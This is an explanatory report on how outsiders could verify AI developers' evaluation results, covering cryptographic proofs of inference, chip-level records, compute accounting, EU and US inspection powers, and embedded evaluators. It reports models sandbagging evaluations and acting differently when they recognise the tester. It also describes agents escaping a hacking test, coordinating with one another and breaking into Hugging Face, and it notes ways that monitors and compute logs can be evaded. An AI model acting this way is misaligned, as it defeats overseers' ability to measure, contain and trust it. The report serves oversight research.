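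South and colleagues could do this only for very small language models. They needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove one step of a model with 250,000 parameters, and a language model takes one step for every token it writes. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that another 2024 system, zkLLM, could prove a calculation by a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Sable itself and FlashProve, both released in November 2026, are faster still. Anthropic built FlashProve with outside collaborators, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

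| | South and colleagues' system | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model tested | 250,000 parameters | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | About 32 billion parameters |
| Speed of proving | 46 minutes per token | About 110 tokens per second on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Cost compared with running the model | Not given | Roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
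| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same 400-billion-parameter model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its reported speed. Anthropic is the source of both that speed and the VerInf figure.

Still, neither new system could prove Alder's test. Its 200 runs could use up to 400 million tokens, which would take one GPU about 42 days to prove at FlashProve's speed, or 42 GPUs about a day. The bigger obstacle is the length of each run, which can reach 2 million tokens. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384.

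The proofs also cover a slightly altered version of the model. A proof needs exact results, but AI chips normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, which gives slightly different results on different setups. Both systems therefore use a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. In one of Solberg's tests, this version chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. On a general-knowledge exam, whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. The effect on a long hacking task is harder to predict, since one different token early on can change what the model does later.

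Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. A failed match is therefore not evidence that a provider swapped models. To avoid this problem, a developer would have to both test and sell the whole-number version.

Some methods save time by giving up certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that checks only a sample of the calculation. The developer's part of the sampled check takes milliseconds.

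An inspector who is allowed to use the model has an option that requires even less computation. Ong's *TOPLOC* describes a way to store a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. All of Alder's runs would need only about 3.2 gigabytes. The inspector later feeds the same text through the model and checks that the fingerprints match, which is faster than generating the text again. This seems most practical for a regulator that can work inside the developer's offices, much as an FDA inspector reads charts at the clinic. Cryptographic proofs are more useful to outsiders who will never get that access.

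None of these methods shows how often the developer ran the test. A developer could run it ten times and prove only the lowest score, and the proof would still be valid.

### Traces left on the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having the chips record evidence of how a developer trained a model. During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights. The chip's built-in control software would copy those weights at random moments and save a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

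An inspector would then pick chips at random, check that nobody had tampered with them, and read the saved hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to exactly the hashed weights, and the inspector would verify it, for example by repeating parts of the training. Governments would also track sales of advanced chips so the inspector would know which chips to sample from.

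Random inspection works much better for large training runs than for trial sites. The FDA has to visit a clinic to find out that it invents patients, but a large training run leaves traces on thousands of chips, and an inspector needs to find only one of those chips. Shavit calculates that for a company with 100,000 chips, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of roughly 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, would take some 24,000 inspections a year.

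Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. Later proposals are in a similar state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes added processors that would issue "receipts" for what a chip had processed, but leaves open how to stop a company from hiding extra work among the declared data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies cryptographic proofs to training, so far for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

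A checker can also monitor a chip from outside by measuring the current it draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one GPU and recorded its current while it was idle or running a small model. Software trained on recordings of this permitted work was then tested on hidden training. It detected all 188 episodes, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

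The method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Incomplete recordings usually cause constant alarms, which the checker will notice, but corrupted recordings can make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson's monitor is also meant to detect training, whereas an evaluation is ordinary use of a finished model. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the monitor could distinguish a reported test run from an unreported one.

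### Does the computing time add up?

A simpler check is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding up the work a company declares and comparing the total with what its chips could have done. The paper rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that development would take less than a year.

Suppose a developer reports 10,000 test runs of a million tokens each. Its model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. The runs total 10¹⁰ tokens, so they take about 2 × 10²¹ operations.

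An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed it does 4 × 10¹⁴, so the whole evaluation should take 5 million seconds on one chip, or about 1,400 chip-hours, but the compute log shows 5,000 chip-hours.

The extra 3,600 chip-hours would be enough for another 26,000 runs that the developer never reported. They could also have an innocent explanation, because chips can work well below 40 percent of their top speed. When a model writes text, a chip can spend much of its time fetching weights from memory or waiting for a tool to finish.

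| Share of top speed that the chips reached | Runs that fit into 5,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 40% | 36,000 |
| 20% | 18,000 |
| 11% | About 10,000 |
| 5% | 4,500 |

At 11 percent, the log matches the report. At 5 percent, the log shows too little compute for the reported runs, and the inspector should ask where the rest took place. So the inspector can't determine from the total alone whether the developer hid 26,000 runs, hid none, or left some chips out of the log.

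The estimate of operations is rough, too. It leaves out the operations spent looking back over earlier text, which grow as a run gets longer, and the operations of any second model that scored the answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar example from training. A company might declare 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

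The check is stronger when the log shows too little time. Even at top speed, 2 × 10²¹ operations take about 560 chip-hours. If the log showed only 300, then some runs didn't happen, the model was smaller than the developer said, or the log was incomplete. (Less precise arithmetic is faster and would lower the minimum, so the inspector also has to know which kind the developer used.)

To find out the real utilization, the inspector could have the developer repeat 100 of the runs on the same equipment and time them. If they take 50 chip-hours, then 10,000 runs should take 5,000, and the log is consistent with the report. If they take 14, then 10,000 runs should take only 1,400, and the developer has to explain the other 3,600 chip-hours in the log. Repeating the runs takes 1 percent of the compute used for the original evaluation, which is less than a cryptographic proof would need.

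But no comparison of totals would find an omission as small as Alder's. The 40 runs that Alder set aside for "wrong settings" used at most 80 million tokens, or about 11 chip-hours for a model of the size in this example running at 40 percent of top speed. A company with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. Shavit's chip inspections wouldn't help either, even for the full evaluation of 10,000 runs. By his formula, an inspector at a company with 100,000 chips would need to examine about 315,000 a month to catch a job that small. A list of individual jobs is far more useful, provided somebody other than the developer keeps it or at least holds time-stamped hashes of it.

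### Where even perfect records fall short

Inspectors can only reconcile the logs of chips they know about. A developer might rent chips elsewhere, or have another company run the test and report only the results it likes. Shavit notes that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features his system needs. Governments might not be able to find all of these chips.

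Records also can't show what a better test would have found. Even if Alder's logs are complete and a proof confirms every answer, a skilled attacker who spent a month on the prompts might get the model to solve 50 percent of the tasks instead of 30 percent. South and colleagues concede that their certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An inspector can look for signs of a half-hearted effort, such as a low token limit or a single unrevised prompt, but somebody has to run the better test to learn what the model would score on it.

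Finally, a model may behave differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Anna could similarly mislead her doctor by taking her tablets only in the week before each visit. The nurse would measure her blood pressure correctly, the chart would match the sponsor's table, and the audit trail would be clean, but her blood pressure would be higher for the rest of the year. Likewise, a signed or proven score confirms only what the model did during the test. To find out whether it behaves the same way for ordinary users, someone would have to compare the test transcripts with records of its everyday use.

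## Who can inspect an AI developer's evaluations today?

As of December 2026, the European Commission has the strongest legal powers to check how an AI developer tested its models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on the model, and fine a developer that refuses or gives false answers. No American regulator appears to have a power over AI developers like the FDA's right to visit a trial site and copy its records. US state laws rely mostly on what developers publish and report, though Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028. The most detailed outside checks so far have depended on the developer's consent.

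| Regime | Access | Records | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, information and the model, on request | Technical documentation, including test results | The Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The audit report, for the life of the model plus five years | An outside auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
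| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published documents and incident reports | In California, originals of redacted documents for five years | State officials, from what developers send them | $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| White House accord | Whatever the company allows | No legal duty | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None |
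| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Documents, written answers and testimony, on demand | Whatever exists when the demand arrives | FTC staff | Court orders, and prosecution for lying or destroying evidence |

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and adds duties for providers of the most powerful models. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

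Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation that providers must draw up, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 also lets the Commission test a model, either when the documents are insufficient or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU.

If the Commission doubted the 30 percent result that Alder, the invented developer, published for its hacking test, it could ask for the test plan, the compute log and the logs of every run. If Alder sent logs of only the 200 reported runs and left out the other 60, its answer would be incomplete. The Commission could also run the 32 tasks that Alder never tried at the planned limit, if Alder still had the same model.

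The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out the limits of this access. Testers may get access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the model's weights and the computers it runs on. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and prepare the model for them, but it also leaves the developer without its own record of the tests if it wants to dispute the result.

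Neither article gives officials a right to enter a developer's offices. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, so the developer always gets some notice, as trial sites normally do.

The duty to keep records is weaker than the power to request them. Developers must document their testing and its results, but the Act does not expressly require them to keep every transcript. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. An inspector could use that copy to check whether the developer later rewrote a result, but not whether the original result was complete.

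The Commission chooses any outside experts, and the developer can only object. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, and a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. But it may count against some of the best candidates, because people usually learn to test the most advanced models by working with the companies that make them.

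Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer risks a fine if it refuses access, ignores a request or supplies misleading information, whether deliberately or through negligence. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could also recall a model already on sale (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

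### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. A Commission spokesman told Borak that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* calls this the first use of the new powers and lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects.

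Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a false answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. Only a formal decision compels a reply. The AI Act's articles don't make this distinction. They require the provider to supply the information and allow fines for failing to comply with a request, so a developer that ignored a "simple" one would take a considerable risk.

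The Commission then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organizations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The requests covered testing by outsiders, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

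On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

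Any system that relies on self-reporting has a serious weakness, because a duty to report incidents quickly doesn't help until somebody notices them. Anthropic, for example, took months to notice its earliest break-ins.

It is less clear how far the inquiry has gone. Hardwareluxx's German report *Hugging-Face-Hack* says that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had found no violation. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face EU investigations. Euronews had already used the word "investigating" in October, so the new report may refer to a more formal stage.

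The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people worked on AI safety, a figure Virkkunen gave before the enforcement powers began. The office has more than 30 companies to question, so it probably can't read many transcripts itself.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers them. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, agreed that the rules don't apply during testing,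 but argued that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

The official's argument may apply to Hugging Face, but it wouldn't apply to a misleading score, because nothing escapes when a developer leaves out 60 runs. The Commission's case over a misleading score would depend on whether the model was on sale in the EU. If it was, the developer had to document its testing, and the Commission could ask about the missing runs. If the developer used the model only inside the company or never released it, the Commission might have no right to see the tests. For an ordinary release, the Commission could probably use its powers only after the model had reached the market.

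### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template the laws share. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

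California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Alder's reported score of 30 percent misled the public about such a risk, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty, unless Alder had made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. But the law doesn't provide for an official to compare the score with the logs. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years, but not necessarily the records of the runs behind it.

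New York nearly adopted a stronger rule on records. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep details of their tests and the results, so that outsiders could replicate the testing. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to follow the California template instead.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, whose main duties begin in 2027. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the US. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls it a shift from making companies describe their safety procedures to making them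 show that the procedures work.

According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are significant gaps. An audit might therefore miss Alder's 60 runs. If Alder promises in its framework to report every completed run, the auditor has a reason to ask for the compute log. If Alder promises only "rigorous testing", it could pass without anyone counting the jobs. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's access, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so the main question is what the auditor will choose to look for.

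In Illinois, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, as a drug sponsor does with its own auditors. Unlike a drug sponsor, the developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted report within 30 days, and officials receive them too.

The fines are small for large developers. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The publicity from a bad audit, or the loss of a cautious customer, would probably cost the company more.

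When Illinois acted, neither California nor New York required a recurring outside audit. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with private auditors and certifiers. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would originally have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits, which would have encouraged them to let outsiders examine them, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. In those versions, neither bill created a state inspectorate.

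### The White House accord and the FTC

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that turned its auditor away would not be breaking the law.

A voluntary accord probably can't replace the state rules either, because it imposes no requirements. Under SB 315, Illinois can accept compliance with federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists laws, regulations and guidance documents as possible sources of such requirements.

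The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. It could demand evaluation logs if they bear on whether a company deceived its customers, but it can only get logs the company still has. The FTC has no general rule requiring developers to keep transcripts, so a company that deleted them before it had reason to expect an inquiry may not have broken any law.

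### Access by consent

The UK's AISI and the American CAISI, both national AI institutes, get access to models through agreements with developers and can't compel a company to hand one over. The access can still be very good. In September, TNW described UK AISI's tests of an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Such access lets the institute see abilities that an ordinary customer can't, but its tests don't show whether OpenAI fully reported its own.

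The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was in the same position when Anthropic offered it access to its Mythos model. Agence Europe quotes Virkkunen as saying that from August 2026, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would be mandatory. Without the power to require access, an agency that publishes harsh findings may not be given access to the next model.

Embedded evaluators could see more of what happens inside a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host evaluators from outside organizations. Anthropic committed to doing so even if nobody else did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. It is unclear whether either company has an evaluator at work yet.

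How much an evaluator can find depends on the terms of their access. An evaluator who can search the compute log at any time could find Alder's extra 60 jobs in an afternoon, while one who only attends meetings and reads finished reports would probably never hear of them. Evaluators' independence also depends on whether they can publish without the company's approval and whether the company can remove them. If the company can remove them, they are closer to a sponsor's auditors than to a regulator's inspectors.

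### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published on 26 August 2026, is the nearest thing so far to a for-cause inspection of an AI evaluation. According to Hardwareluxx, the break-in began on 9 July during ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit security flaws. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied its test environment with program packages, and used it to reach the internet. The agents then got into Hugging Face's working systems.

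METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Hardwareluxx says the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring program worked. The test score alone couldn't have shown which explanation was right. METR evidently had access to the agents' messages and at least some of their reasoning.

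METR had no legal power to demand any of this, so OpenAI could decide which records to provide and on what conditions. METR couldn't establish from those records alone that they were complete, and it described the investigation as "brief" in its title. METR also needs access to future OpenAI models for its other work, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Nothing suggests that this changed its findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI.

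An FDA inspector investigating a complaint can insist on seeing records that the site would rather not show. METR had an advantage that few inspectors of AI evaluations will have, because the victim, Hugging Face, also kept records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Anyone who could compare that list with OpenAI's logs would have a strong check on what happened at Hugging Face, but not on what the agents wrote to each other inside OpenAI. In an ordinary evaluation, no outside company holds a second set of logs, and the developer has less reason to invite anyone in because there is no public scandal to explain.

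### Protection for insiders

Employees may be even more important as informants at an AI developer than they were at Ranbaxy, because outsiders have few other ways to learn that an evaluation run is missing.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the developer if they reasonably believe that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The developer can't use a contract to prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has added its own internal reporting requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

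The EU's AI Office has launched an online tool for whistleblowers, and EU law protects people who report violations of the AI Act that they learned about through their work. An engineer employed in San Francisco could use the tool, but EU law probably wouldn't protect her from being fired for doing so.

California's test is easier to meet than the one Brook Jackson's retaliation claim against Ventavia failed, because the employee doesn't have to show that she was trying to expose fraud against the government. But it covers fewer people. The engineer who set aside Alder's 40 runs for "wrong settings" would probably qualify, if testing for dangerous abilities was her job. An accountant who noticed that the company had paid for 260 jobs and reported 200 probably would not, though other employment laws might protect him.

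## Which features of trial inspection carry over to AI, and which do not?

The method of a trial inspection carries over well. An inspector could compare an AI developer's published score with the original records and find out who left out what. Parts of this work would be easier than at a clinic. The FDA's power over drug companies would be harder to copy. Drug companies let inspectors in because they need the agency's approval to sell a drug, but in most places an AI developer can release a model without anyone's approval.

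### Proposals for auditors and regulators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving private auditors access to confidential information so that they can check developers' safety claims and judge the developers' practices against relevant standards. It defines four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough one.

At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks on a system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they spend months and see more records, including samples of test logs and compute allocation records. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception, which a trial inspector can't do because a nurse may have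 invented the reading in the chart.

How the auditors draw their sample matters as much as the level. If they picked from the 200 runs that Alder, the invented developer, reported, they would never see the 60 it left out, so they would have to pick from the compute log instead.

Others have proposed a regulator that approves models as the FDA approves drugs. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency and independent audits to a US Senate subcommittee. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on a new agency but calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It argues that the FDA's approach suits a finished application, such as a program that reads X-rays, better than a general model, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) raises a similar doubt and adds that the product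 a regulator would be approving is hard to define.

Supporters reply that approval forces the developer to produce the evidence. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, a speaker says that the burden of proof now often falls on the regulator, whereas a drug company has to show that its drug is safe and works. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering approval for frontier models, but only after governments have taken several preparatory steps. Opponents such as Thierer and Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, expect licensing to cause technological stagnation.

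Inspection can begin before this debate is settled. An inspector needs only Alder's logs and test plan to decide whether its 30 percent matches the logs, whereas a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell needs some idea of what could go wrong.

### What developers have agreed to

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting in the embedded evaluators they had promised in September. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.

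| | FDA inspector at a trial site | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checkers | The FDA | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Records | All records of the trial, and the systems that hold them | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | The inspector interviews the investigator and her staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Apollo talks to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
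| Publication | The FDA publishes the classification | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

METR's terms are close to an inspector's, except that Anthropic chose METR. But Anthropic doesn't offer the same terms to every reviewer. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

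Apollo's terms are stricter. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. This may be tolerable if Apollo can get the underlying records, since the FDA also used Thakur's tip about Ranbaxy to guide its search, not as proof. The limits on conversation are probably worse, because an engineer with something awkward to report may not want OpenAI to know about the meeting. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, complaining that assessors also can't read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

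### Where AI is easier to inspect

There are so few AI developers that a regulator could visit every one each year. The European Commission sent its first requests for information to just over 30 companies. The regulator wouldn't need a tool to rank developers by risk, and no developer could count on avoiding inspection, as a dishonest clinic usually can. But the same inspectors and employees would meet every year and might become too friendly.

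An inspector can also repeat an AI evaluation, whereas nobody can retake Anna's blood pressure for 14 March 2025. If Alder has kept the model, the harness and the tasks, the inspector can run all 200 attempts again. Suppose the model now solves 45 percent of them instead of the published 30 percent. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 500.

Repeating the test is much less useful for small discrepancies. With 200 runs, the published score has a margin of error of about 6 points. Even if the inspector repeated the test thousands of times and found a true rate of 34 percent, Alder's 30 percent could have been due to chance. The inspector would need the logs to tell whether somebody had left runs out.

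The model may also detect who is testing it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, describes an experiment in which the AI lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity of the person asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when that person appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an inspector should still repeat the test with the original prompts, word for word, without mentioning an inspection.

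Finally, AI evaluation records are digital from the start. An FDA inspector may have time to check only 15 of Dr Brandt's 40 charts, but a program can match every one of Alder's jobs to a log in minutes. However, Alder may hold every copy of the logs, so someone outside the company should keep time-stamped hashes of them.

### No standard and no approval

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, says that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring that risk. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so other scientists can judge it.

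She is right about the larger question of whether a model is safe. But the FDA inspected trials for more than two decades before the first version of E6 appeared. Inspectors could still check a trial against its own protocol and the American rules of the time. An inspector could similarly hold Alder to its own test plan. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes much the same thing, with evaluators who would try to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims.

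This gives Alder a reason to claim as little as possible. If it promises only "rigorous testing", the inspector has almost nothing to compare with the logs. Governments would therefore need at least a short rule requiring developers to write a test plan in advance, log every run and keep the logs for a fixed time. The AI Now Institute considers such documentation duties a large improvement in themselves, because they also create records that law enforcement can use later.

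The lack of an approval decision is a more serious problem. AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's strength comes from controlling entry to the market. AI has no comparable control. A drug company that loses its charts may be unable to show that its drug works, so the missing records hurt the company itself. Alder can usually carry on selling its model after losing its transcripts, and may even be better off without them if they come from a test for dangerous abilities.

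Fines can replace some of this pressure, and the EU can impose large ones. Customers can add to it, just as doctors and insurers can refuse to prescribe or pay for bad drugs. Brundage and colleagues want government buyers to apply similar pressure by demanding audits. Lawmakers could also copy the FDA's treatment of missing records without copying its approval system, by treating a legally required test as never run if the developer has no records of it. These measures would all be weaker than the power to refuse approval, but they would give developers a reason to keep their logs.

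Approval before sale might come too late for AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened long before the model's release, so tests of the finished model could not have prevented it. Drug companies must also apply to the FDA earlier, before they first test a drug in people. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a check before a developer first lets a new model work on its internal systems.

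### Models that change within weeks

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They suggest every finding state its assumptions and expire when those no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest.

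The problem affects some findings much more than others. If an inspector establishes that Alder left out 60 runs in March, that finding will still be true in December, but the March score may no longer describe the model on sale. An inspector could use a hash of the tested model's weights to determine whether the weights had changed, but not whether Alder had changed the filters or the harness.

### Secrets, skills and pay

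Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The concern is legitimate, because a frontier model's secrets may be easier to steal from a small nonprofit than from the developer.

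But outsiders can also improve security. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An inspector of evaluations needs the test plan, the logs and the compute records, but the weights can stay on Alder's machines even when the inspector repeats a test. In drug trials, trade-secret law restricts what the FDA may disclose, but not what its inspectors may see. The same rule would work for AI if inspectors read sensitive files on the developer's premises and took away as little as possible.

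Finding qualified people may be harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Judging how a company builds its models may require that, but comparing records takes less expertise. An FDA inspector doesn't have to be a cardiologist to see that 141 became 131, and can bring a specialist when the question is medical.

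The remaining objection is that developers choose and sometimes pay the people who check them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments. It does accept free access to models, which a developer could withdraw.

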